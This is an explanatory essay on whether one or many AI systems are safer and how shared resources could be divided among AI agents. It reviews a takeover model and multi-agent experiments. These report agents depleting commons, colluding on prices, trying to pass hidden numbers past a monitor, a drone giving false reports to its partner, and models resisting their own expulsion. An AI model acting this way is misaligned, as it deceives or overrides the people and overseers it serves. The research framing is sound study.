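Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the "polarity problem" as the question of how likely a single superintelligent system is to end up in control, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI system exists. They call that outcome unipolar. In a multipolar outcome, several systems shape the future together. In a draft paper, they tentatively conclude that a multipolar outcome would be safer for people.

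In one thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of a good future. If many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people might protect themselves by joining a coalition, as small countries do. But a long war among the other systems could kill people.

Having more AI systems helps against a takeover by one of them, but it can increase the risk of attacks that are easy to carry out and hard to stop. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one dangerous system exists is then 10% with one system and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a single system could release a deadly virus before anyone stopped it, having ten systems would be much worse than having one. But ten could be much safer if a dangerous system had to overpower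 the other nine to do serious harm.

For takeovers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of two systems. The first to become powerful prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

AT < LT + DT

where AT is the time needed to attack, DT the time needed to defend, and LT the second system's lag behind the first. If the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance falls to about 0.3%.

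Attackers may have an advantage at first. If a system's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that they find different ones and the attack succeeds. With enough effort, the defender could find and repair nearly all the flaws, which would give the defender the advantage. Automatic repair of software flaws would therefore make a multipolar outcome more likely, and would be useful anyway.

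A leader that could win might still decide not to try. Give victory a value of V to the leader, peace a value of N, and a failed attack a value of L. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

(N − L) / (V − L)

Suppose a successful attack is worth V = 100 to the leader, not attacking is worth N = 60 and a failed attack is worth L = 0. Attacking is then the better choice on average only if the chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack left the leader no worse off than not attacking, so that L was also 60, any chance of success would be enough. Rivals can therefore deter an attack by making failure worse for the attacker, for instance by refusing to trade with it or by cutting off its chip supply.

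Each additional rival makes a complete victory harder. A leader with an 80% chance of defeating any one rival has only a 33% chance of defeating all five if there are five and the outcomes are independent. If all five run on similar software, though, one flaw could disable them all, and the chance might stay near 80%. Uncertainty also helps keep rivals in check, because a system that does not know whether it is ahead has a reason to spend resources on defence in case a stronger rival is preparing to attack.

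Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems fight only once and do not bargain, so their model probably overestimates the danger where trade is valuable. They also warn against simply encouraging more companies to build powerful AI. More developers would shorten the leader's head start, but would also make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems and to find and disable one that had escaped control.

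## What happens when AI agents share a scarce resource without enforced rules?

AI systems can ruin a resource they all depend on without ever attacking one another. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of language-model agents a shared stock or service with no enforced limit on what each may take. The agents mostly managed well when there was enough for everyone, but most groups ran down the stock or overloaded the service when there was too little. Cautious instructions and small groups sometimes led to much better results under scarcity.

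### A stock that regrows and a service that overloads

Most of the experiments use one of two games. In one, agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as a fishery. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 tonnes each from a full lake, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If they take 12 each, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The second harvest leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third round they try to take 60 tonnes and empty the lake.

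One greedy agent is enough to cause a collapse. If it takes 12 tonnes while the other four keep taking 10, the stock before each harvest falls from 100 to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, and the fifth harvest empties the lake. The greedy agent gets 2 extra tonnes in each of the first four rounds but nothing from the sixth round on. It would do better to hold back if it cares about the sixth round and expects the others to hold back too.

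The other game is about a service with a fixed capacity. Overuse does no lasting damage, but too many requests at once stop the service from working. For example, if seven delivery robots share two chargers, they block one another whenever more than two arrive at once. The capacity-to-population ratio, the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the number that want it, is then 2/7, or about 0.29.

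If each robot turns up with probability 2/7, independently of the rest, two will come on average. For N agents, a capacity of C and a probability p, the chance of an overload is

P = 1 − Σ (N choose a) × pᵃ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed from a = 0 to C

No robot comes 9% of the time, one comes 27% of the time and two come 32% of the time, which leaves a 32% chance that three or more come and overload the chargers. If the robots come less often, with a probability of 1/7 each, the overload rate falls to about 7%, but only one robot comes on average and a charger usually stands idle. A timetable would prevent overloads and keep both chargers busy, but someone would have to write it and the robots would have to follow it.

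### Copies of one model drain a shared reserve

GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) was an early test of whether groups of language-model agents can preserve a renewable resource. Most groups failed. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked when depletion begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

In one simulation, four households share an energy reserve. Each household can store 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus daytime electricity in its own battery and wants 10 kWh at night. Together they are 11 kWh short each night, which they can request from the reserve. Each can also switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. If the reserve runs out, they have to buy expensive electricity from the grid.

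The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the regrowth rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. Heavy use also wears the reserve out and lowers its capacity. By changing r alone, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could make the largest daily gain more or less than the 11 kWh the households lacked.

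In each run, four copies of the same model played the households for 24 rounds. There were ten runs for each combination of model and regrowth rate. Each agent was told to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and was warned that heavy use of the reserve would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate and were not told to cooperate or to preserve the reserve.

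The last three columns below show how far below half full the reserve was, on average, at the end of each night. A value of 0 means it was never below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Largest daily gain | Shortfall divided by largest gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
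| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The households began to deplete the reserve as soon as they wanted more than it could regrow. At the lowest regrowth rate, they practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between the 14th and 20th rounds depending on the model. Faster regrowth did not help when demand rose with it. In a test with a regrowth rate of 0.90 and a nightly shortfall of 16.2 kWh, which keeps the ratio at 1.2, the average gap was 0.63 or more for every model.

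The agents could have avoided this by giving up fairly little energy. At the lowest regrowth rate, the four households together had to save about 1.8 kWh a night, or less than 0.5 kWh each. By a rough calculation that ignores wear, households that kept the reserve half full would have gone without about 35 kWh in total over the 24 rounds. Households that always requested everything they lacked would have gone without about 110 kWh, nearly all of it after the reserve ran out.

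Grok's copies seem to have always requested the full shortfall. Doing so would make total requests average 1.11 times the largest daily gain over the first 12 rounds, which is the figure Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report for Grok. It would also empty the reserve in about the 14th or 15th round, and Grok's runs emptied it in round 14 on average. An agent that always requests its full shortfall preserves the reserve whenever regrowth covers its needs, even without restraint. The good results at the higher regrowth rates are therefore weak evidence that the agents were looking after the reserve.

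Emptying the reserve also had mild consequences. A household could cover its 7 kWh of essential demand from its own surplus, so it mainly had to switch off flexible demand when the reserve ran out. At the lowest regrowth rate, grid purchases averaged 17 to 40 kWh per run, at most about 4% of the electricity the households wanted.

### Were the agents selfish or short-sighted?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two computer calculations. In one, a planner chose a single policy for all four households that was best for the group. In the other, each household chose the policy that was best for itself. Both calculations counted a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off, and gave later rounds less weight than earlier ones.

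When each round counted 95% as much as the one before, both calculations kept the reserve at least half full. Even selfish households had enough reason to preserve it. When each round counted only 90% as much, a shortage ten rounds away mattered about a third as much as one in the current round, and the selfish households drained the reserve. Their gaps were 0.356 and 0.582 at the two lowest regrowth rates, very close to Grok's. The other two models did slightly better than the selfish households.

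Short-sightedness therefore fits the results better than selfishness alone, but it only describes what happened to the reserve. Agents that misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or that expected the others to drain it anyway, could have produced the same pattern. The agents also didn't know how long the run would last. A household that believed each round had a 10% chance of being the last would have good reason to give the next round only 90% as much weight as the current one.

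Giving the models more computation through a higher reasoning setting had inconsistent effects. At the lowest regrowth rate, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, and Grok's barely changed. Chance could explain the differences for GPT and Grok.

### Too many requests at once

Commercial models have also done badly in the overload game. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran it 43 times with groups of three or four agents. An agent scored a point if it asked for a place and there was room, or if it stayed away and the service was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and how many had asked for a place in recent rounds, but could not communicate.

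When four agents shared a service with two places, groups using large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Groups using smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the group would have overloaded the service in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison between large and small models is unreliable, because the groups also differed in their instructions and in how much randomness the experimenters added to their choices.

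The scoring itself encourages overloads. In a group of four, an agent that asks wins if at most one of the other three asks, while an agent that stays away wins only if all three ask. If exactly two others ask, the agent loses either way. When the others ask half the time, asking wins 50% of the time and staying away wins 12.5%, so a selfish agent should ask more than half the time. The two choices are equally good when everyone asks about 65% of the time, which overloads the service in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this rate, so their result may reflect the incentives more than poor reasoning. The larger models did worse than selfish agents would.

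Mori and Johnson's explanation is that similar models reason alike and therefore ask at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Correlation between agents' requests would matter a great deal in large groups. When 100 independent agents each request the resource half the time, demand usually stays between 40 and 60 requests. A correlation of 0.1 widens that range to about 17 to 83. But the correlation was close to zero in the groups of three that Mori and Johnson checked, so those agents mostly caused overloads by asking too often.

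How often the agents asked for a place depended strongly on a sentence or two in their instructions. In groups of three sharing one place, agents whose instructions described them as optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and agents that expected past patterns to repeat did so in 81%. Cautious agents did so in only 25%, about as often as they would if each independently asked a third of the time. But across all the runs, the agents that asked least often typically went more than 70 rounds without a place, and three of them never got one in 100 rounds.

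### Does more sophistication help?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran the overload game with seven agents and between one and six places. He used much smaller models, with 124 to 410 million weights, because cheap devices such as sensors or chargers might run models of that size without an internet connection. These agents did not know how many places or other agents there were.

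Each model saw a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. The experiment's software then calculated f, the chance the model gave to there being enough room. An agent's disposition d, between 0 and 1, determined whether it followed that forecast or did the opposite. Its chance of asking was

d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

If the forecast gave an 80% chance of room, an agent with a disposition of 1 asked 80% of the time, and an agent with a disposition of 0 asked 20% of the time. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

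| Level | Models | Dispositions change with experience | Agents sense and join groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When places were scarce, level 1 caused the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When places were plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best and rarely caused an overload. The results for all five levels crossed near a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.5, and those for levels 4 and 5 also crossed with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should use different models that learn.

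This comparison favours level 1 when places are scarce. Johnson built the level 1 agents, the simplest, to ask with a probability of exactly C/N, a number the other agents never learned. The dispositions at levels 4 and 5 were spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the start. If the models make the same forecast, these agents ask half the time on average, or 3.5 requests from seven agents, regardless of the forecast or the number of places.

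The table compares the chance of an overload when seven agents each ask independently with probability C/N and when each asks independently with probability 1/2.

| Places | Ask with probability C/N | Ask half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, a ratio of about 0.5, as Johnson's results do. With one place, agents that ask half the time cause an overload in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. His learning agents did not choose independently at random, but much of the difference between the levels may come from how often they asked rather than how sophisticated they were. Asking half the time also wastes places when there are many. At level 5, demand stayed around three or four even when more places were free.

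Groups still had some effect of their own. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. One group tended to ask when the other stayed away, which limited how many asked together. With 15 agents, the ability to join groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there were places for 40% of the agents, but raised it by 8.9 points when there were places for 67%. Johnson calls these groups tribes and compares them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*. But he programmed the rules for joining and leaving a group, so the experiment does not show that AI agents would form tribes without such rules. In Mori and Johnson's study, the "tribes" are only categories the researchers sorted agents into afterwards.

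When the service had one place, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, although the service was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson presents this as individual success alongside collective failure, but the agents won mostly by staying away when others requested the place. Nobody can use it during an overload, so they could have used it in at most 8.5% of rounds. Staying away helps if a failed request wastes energy, but an electric car that always stays away does not get charged.

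### Why large groups may do worse

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, because asking a model what to do in every round is too slow and expensive for hundreds of agents. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish strategies or ones that served the group. The models wrote 9,216 programs for three games, one of which had a stock that regrows.

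In that game, each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and grows back to its full size. If everyone takes the larger share, nothing remains and the game is effectively over.

An agent gains more from being greedy in a larger group. If one of four agents always takes the larger share while the others hold back, the stock falls by more than half over 20 rounds. The greedy agent collects about 15% more than it would have by holding back, and each of the others collects about 42% less. In a group of 64, one greedy agent lowers the stock by less than 2%, so it collects almost twice as much as it would have by holding back, and the others lose very little. Every agent has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the stock disappears in a single round.

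Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective, for their AI assistant. After each set of games, every user compared results with another randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the outcome in the regrowing-stock game after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

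| Size of each group | Users choosing the collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups also help because some consist entirely of cooperative agents. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about 6% of groups of four contain no selfish agent, and these groups do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 would almost always contain at least one selfish agent.

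The choice of model matters even when users ask for cooperation. Groups of 64 in which every agent used one of Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50% welfare, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size. Willis and colleagues point out that developers could read and test these strategies before release because they are programs, which is harder to do with an agent that decides what to do in each round.

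The simulated users care only about earnings and can switch models freely. Real users may stay with a familiar product or follow the developer's default settings, which would slow the spread of selfish strategies. A cloud service with thousands of customers is still much more like the group of 64 than the group of four.

### When thinking costs energy

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models energy budgets and deducted energy for every token. A model with 9 billion weights lost 1.5 times as much energy per token as one with 4 billion. Agents earned energy by answering test questions, and those that correctly answered the same question had to share the reward. An agent with no energy left stopped working until another agent donated some.

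When instructed to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, while the other two averaged 14 and 5. The experiment deducted more energy per token from these two larger models, and they also wrote more. When the deduction per token was the same for every model, none ran out of energy, so the unequal rates caused much of the larger models' trouble.

The agents never donated energy when they were working for themselves, but they began to when told to maximise the group's total energy. One of the smallest models spent 29% of its turns donating, mostly to revive the two largest, and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. The larger models lasted longer as a result, but they still used more energy than they gained, so the donations helped keep the least efficient agents running.

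The agents could also recommend jobs to one another before choosing. Without these discussions, the number of times several agents chose the same job rose from about 13 to 21 per run among self-interested agents, and from 9 to 21 among cooperative ones. But the discussions used energy, and the largest self-interested model lasted about 16 rounds without them, compared with 5 when it had to use energy to talk.

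Halving the number of jobs did not cause a general collapse, but this is only weak reassurance, because there were still six jobs a day for five agents, and a new set arrived each day however many the agents had used. Sabotage was also rare. An agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to everyone, but only one model ever did this, four times in all. It had to give up its own chance to work that day, so the agents may have avoided sabotage because it wasn't worthwhile. In the competitive runs, they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

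Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times and warn that different wording might change the results. The finding on donations is probably the most reliable, because donations differed so much between the two sets of instructions.

### Would real AI systems behave like this?

None of these experiments tested AI systems that held real chips, ran part of an electricity grid or controlled robots. Willis and colleagues cite a similar problem outside the laboratory, where programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline. Those programs were competing for a real shared resource, but they may have been following fixed instructions, so the case provides little evidence about how AI agents reason.

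The overload game is a fair model of sharing chips, because a chip that is busy now is free again later. But a cloud provider can queue requests, raise prices or refuse new work, so its customers don't have to guess how many others will want the chips. The game fits better where no one controls access, for example when devices from different manufacturers share a radio channel.

The regrowing reserve is much less like real electricity. An empty battery charges at least as readily as a half-full one, and tomorrow's sunshine does not depend on how much energy is left tonight. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their regrowth rule is an abstraction. The rule is why an empty reserve is so hard to restore, so agents sharing a real battery could overuse it one night and recover the next day.

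Most of the models were small or cheap. More capable models might be better at anticipating the long-term consequences, as Gemini seemed to be when it had more time to reason. But the other two models did not improve with more reasoning, and the large models in Mori and Johnson's study did badly even though they had information about the capacity. More capable agents may also be better at finding ways to take more than their share. The experiments are too few and too different to establish which effect would be stronger.

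Sharing could be easier among copies of one model than among rival systems. A developer that runs all the copies can instruct them all to limit their use, or assign each a share. In the household experiment, the agents had no such instruction and did not know that the others were copies of themselves. Companies that compete for the same electricity or chips cannot instruct one another's systems, and each has some reason to let its own systems take more.

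Most of the experiments also prevented the agents from communicating, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate without permission. Communication could help agents agree on limits, as the recommendations in *The Energy Society* helped them avoid choosing the same jobs, but it could also help some of them collude against the rest. Other experiments test whether rules can produce the restraint that was missing here. Some let agents write laws, some guarantee each agent a place in the queue, and some give agents unequal rights.

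The agents tried to maximise their own supply or score because the researchers told them to. Changing one sentence in the instructions could reduce overloads from 89% of rounds to 25%. But the company or user who writes an agent's instructions may want it to take more, especially if restrained agents earn less.

None of the games let an agent use what it gained to become stronger. A household that took more from the reserve could not buy a larger battery, and an agent that won a place could not use it to run more copies of itself. Outside the games, an AI system can use computing power to acquire more of it, so one that takes a little more than its share could take much more later.

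## Which rules could keep control of resources divided?

Rules could limit how much of a resource each AI system may use, or require several parties to agree before a system gets any of it. Limits work only if someone can count the separate systems, which is hard when an AI system can copy itself. Requiring agreement works only if the parties are independent. In 2026, most powers to cut off an AI system's resources are still each held by a single company or government office.

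### Dividing several resources at once

A single resource is easy to divide fairly. Three users who share processors can have a third each, and if one wants only 20%, the other two can have 40% each. Engineers call this max-min fairness because it makes the smallest share as large as possible. Users gain nothing by exaggerating their needs, because nobody gets more than an equal share until the others have all they asked for.

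Most computing jobs need both processors and memory, but in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to such jobs. A user's dominant resource is the one whose total supply it takes the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule makes dominant shares equal for all users.

Suppose that A and B share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 11% of the processors and 22% of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors. Whenever there is room, the scheduling software starts a task for whichever has the smaller share of its dominant resource. A ends up running 3 tasks and B runs 2, which gives A two-thirds of the memory and B two-thirds of the processors.

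| User | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 12 GB | 12/18 = 67% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 6/9 = 67% |

Both users do better than they would with half of the hardware each, which would let A run 2.25 tasks and B run 1.5.

Other rules that sound fair have worse results. One adds up each user's percentages of processors and memory and makes the totals equal. In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues, this gives one user 43% of the processors and 43% of the memory, so that user would do better with half of the machines to itself. Another rule gives everyone equal shares and lets them trade. This makes fuller use of the hardware but rewards lying. In the example with 9 processors, B would get 55% of them by trading honestly and 60% by claiming that its tasks need 2 GB. Under dominant resource fairness, B would still get two thirds of the processors if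 it told the same lie.

Users sometimes inflate their demand to get more resources. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, one search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, and some users ran pointless loops to qualify. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) says that large computing clusters have widely adopted Dominant Resource Fairness, partly because it discourages such tricks. The rule would work the same way if the users were AI agents.

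### Why copies need registered owners

Dominant resource fairness does not protect against a user who pretends to be several users. Suppose that B opens extra accounts and runs its usual tasks from all of them. No account lies about what its tasks need, and the scheduler gives every account the same dominant share, s. A then uses 4.5s processors and each of B's accounts uses 9s. All 9 processors are busy, so if B has k accounts,

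4.5s + 9ks = 9, which gives s = 1 / (k + 0.5)

The table assumes that users can run fractions of a task.

| B's accounts | A's share of the memory | B's total share of the processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes how attackers use false identities to take a disproportionate share of resources that a network is supposed to divide equally. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the same thing can happen when AI agents share access to a system that governs them. The paper calls the gain from false identities "a structural consequence", which can occur even if all the software works correctly.

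A person who opens 100 accounts is still one person, but if an AI system starts 100 copies of itself, each with its own task and notes, it is unclear whether they are one user or 100. If a rule gives each copy its own share of resources, whoever can start the most copies gets nearly everything, and every system has a reason to start more.

The rule could count owners instead of agents. Max-min fairness allows weights, so that one user gets twice as much as another, and all of a company's agents could share a single weight. Every agent would then need a registered identity, as Brin also proposes, linked to a person or company legally responsible for it. The American export rule on remote access to chips already depends on who the customer's parent company is, which makes it harder to gain by setting up subsidiaries.

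Registration would not settle how large the weights should be. Equal weights would let a start-up with ten customers claim as much computing as a company with ten million, while weights based on the number of customers would let the largest company keep its lead. Registration also does little about stolen accounts, since a runaway agent using a hospital's login would count as the hospital.

Hardware might help identify copies. Keep the Future Human describes chips that could prove which code, data and amount of computing produced a model. A registry could use these proofs to detect when two supposedly separate systems come from the same training run. However, an owner could disguise a copy by training it a little further, so the registry would have to decide how different a copy must be to count as a new system.

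### Queues, penalties and prices

Even with a fixed number of users, AI agents may use a rule against one another. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a queue for a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Agents A, B and C each had a job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for finishing that stage.

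An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue and could "guarantee" another agent, moving that agent to the front. In four of six trials, A used a guarantee after its first stage, and it never guaranteed B, which was already next. C often guaranteed A in return. One of C's explanations was "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When guarantees were free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, leaving B unable to finish its job.

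Huang and colleagues then charged $80 for each guarantee. With this fee, the alliance ended once A had completed both stages, because A had no reason to pay to help C again. The researchers report fewer cases in which two agents monopolised the cheap hours.

But the fee did not help B. After A's second stage, only 4 cheap hours remained, too few for B's first stage, and B could not afford the $900 it would cost at the higher price. C completed only its first stage. The fee therefore cut the number of finished jobs from two to one.

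Without guarantees, nobody would have finished. The three first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too few for anyone's second stage. That stage costs $600 at the higher price, and each agent would have had only $500. The alliance was unfair to B, but 20 cheap hours were never enough for more than two jobs. A lottery for two places would have completed as many jobs and given each agent the same chance.

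The agents did poorly with a collective penalty too. In another of the experiments, five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 units of computing per round. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total stayed within 20, every agent got what it asked for. Otherwise each got

request × (20 / total requests)²

If all five asked for 4 units, they got 4 each. If they all asked for 8, they got only 2 each, and half of the server's capacity went unused.

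Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, and the agents overloaded the server under all of them. Asking the agents to put avoiding overload ahead of their own results reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. The researchers conclude that such systems may need hard limits or better ways to coordinate.

Under this formula, an agent that holds back gets less. If four agents ask for 4 units each and the fifth asks for 8, the fifth gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. A selfish agent does best by asking for 8 whatever the others do. Max-min fairness would have given each agent 4 units, as long as they all wanted at least that much, and asking for 8 would have gained nothing. This rule would probably have prevented the waste without any change to the agents' instructions.

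A market could also divide resources, but the agents might collude on prices. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost each agent 10 per unit. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and the sellers could message one another. Competition should have pushed the price down to about 10.

Over ten rounds, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of the five that also advised the agents to value long-term returns, and in three of the five that added a patient personality. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences between the versions. Still, some groups of sellers kept prices up without being told to collude. Agents bidding for chips could similarly keep their bids low, at the expense of the chips' owner.

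A monitor that reads the agents' messages might prevent some collusion. In another test, one agent tried to pass a secret number to a second while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The first two failed in all ten runs. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so the result is weak evidence of what today's best systems could hide.

### Agents that write their own laws

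The researchers chose the rules in these experiments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules in an extended version of the fishing game GovSim. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 fish per round to survive. After each harvest, they could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the game and showed the agents what effects it would have. If a majority voted for the law, it ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel an agent.

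Rehm ran each version of the game 40 times, five times with each of eight models. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Supply | Sustainable harvest by the end | Fish needed per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

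There is weak evidence that laws helped when fish were plentiful. Rehm paired each run that allowed laws with a similar run that did not, and the outcomes differed in 15 pairs. The run with laws did better in 12 of these and worse in 3. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only 3.5% of the time. But this was one of six comparisons, any of which could have looked impressive by luck, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21.1%.

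When fish were scarce, the lake could not feed all five agents, so they had to find food elsewhere or reduce their number. They often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all three levels of supply, about 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named the agent to be expelled, and only 1.6% of those passed.

Agents were much more likely to approve an expulsion when the preview of the law's effects showed no victim. Rehm took one law from the experiment and asked the models to vote on different versions of it. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effect. A gap remained even when voters could read the whole program, although most of them described the expulsion correctly in their own words.

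A reserve of 100 fish raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The reserve was more than enough to cover the shortage, since the agents would have lacked only 7 fish per round, or 84 in total, even if the lake had been at its smallest throughout. But nobody got any of the reserve until the agents passed a law to distribute it, and most groups still failed.

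Giving the models more time to reason also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every successful group had lost a member because of a law. When one agent could make laws without a vote, the success rate was 15%, a result that could be due to chance.

Cutting off an AI system's chips is similar to expelling an agent from the lake, and AI systems may be bad judges of whether it should happen to them. One of the Qwen models approved 85% of its own proposals to expel another agent, but only 3% of its proposals to expel itself. Models' support for their own removal also ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence in their instructions. If AI systems voted on how to share chips, whoever wrote their instructions could control the result.

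### One agent with more rights than the rest

Votes and equal shares depend on the rules binding everyone. Borah (2026) tested what happens when they don't in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four agents shared a pool of up to $120 for 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Ordinary agents could each take up to $30 per round, without seeing what the others took in that round.

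In one version, three workers chose first and a boss chose last. The boss had the same $30 limit but could see what the workers had taken. In another version, a king chose last and could take everything that was left. A third version let the king lie to the others about how much was in the pool. The table averages Borah's detailed results for six models, each tested five times in every version.

| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
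|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90% |
| One boss | 47% |
| One king | 23% |
| One king who could lie | 13% |

Letting one player move last and see the others' choices cut survival by about half, even when that player had no right to take more. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5 preserved the pool every time as boss but never as king, while GPT-4o preserved it every time in both roles. As king, GPT-4o took little until the last round and then took a large share, so its smaller takes may have depended on there being more rounds to come.

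The game's scoring encouraged overuse. An agent earned 1 point for every $3 it took, and every agent earned 0.25 points for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that took $3 therefore gained 0.25 points overall, while the other three each lost 0.75. Equal agents had the same incentive but usually resisted it, so the scoring alone does not explain the collapses under bosses and kings.

An agent that controls what others know can gain in similar ways. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a drone with a full map reported each location's value to its partner. It gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, often steering the partner away from places it then visited itself.

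A cloud provider that also builds AI systems may have some of the boss's advantages. It can see roughly how much computing its customers use, and it may be able to decide last how much to keep for itself. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic while running its own models. A contract can guarantee the customer's share, but the provider will usually know better than the customer whether it is honoring the contract.

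### What made human commons last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed well for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to have in common. Each condition may have a counterpart for AI systems that share chips.

| Ostrom's condition | Possible counterpart for shared chips |
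|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | A registered owner for every agent |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Different limits for training and inference |
| Users can help to change the rules | Votes for customers as well as providers |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Auditors who do not depend on one AI company |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Slower service before disconnection |
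| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A tribunal that can decide within hours |
| Governments respect the users' right to make rules | Legal recognition of agreed limits |
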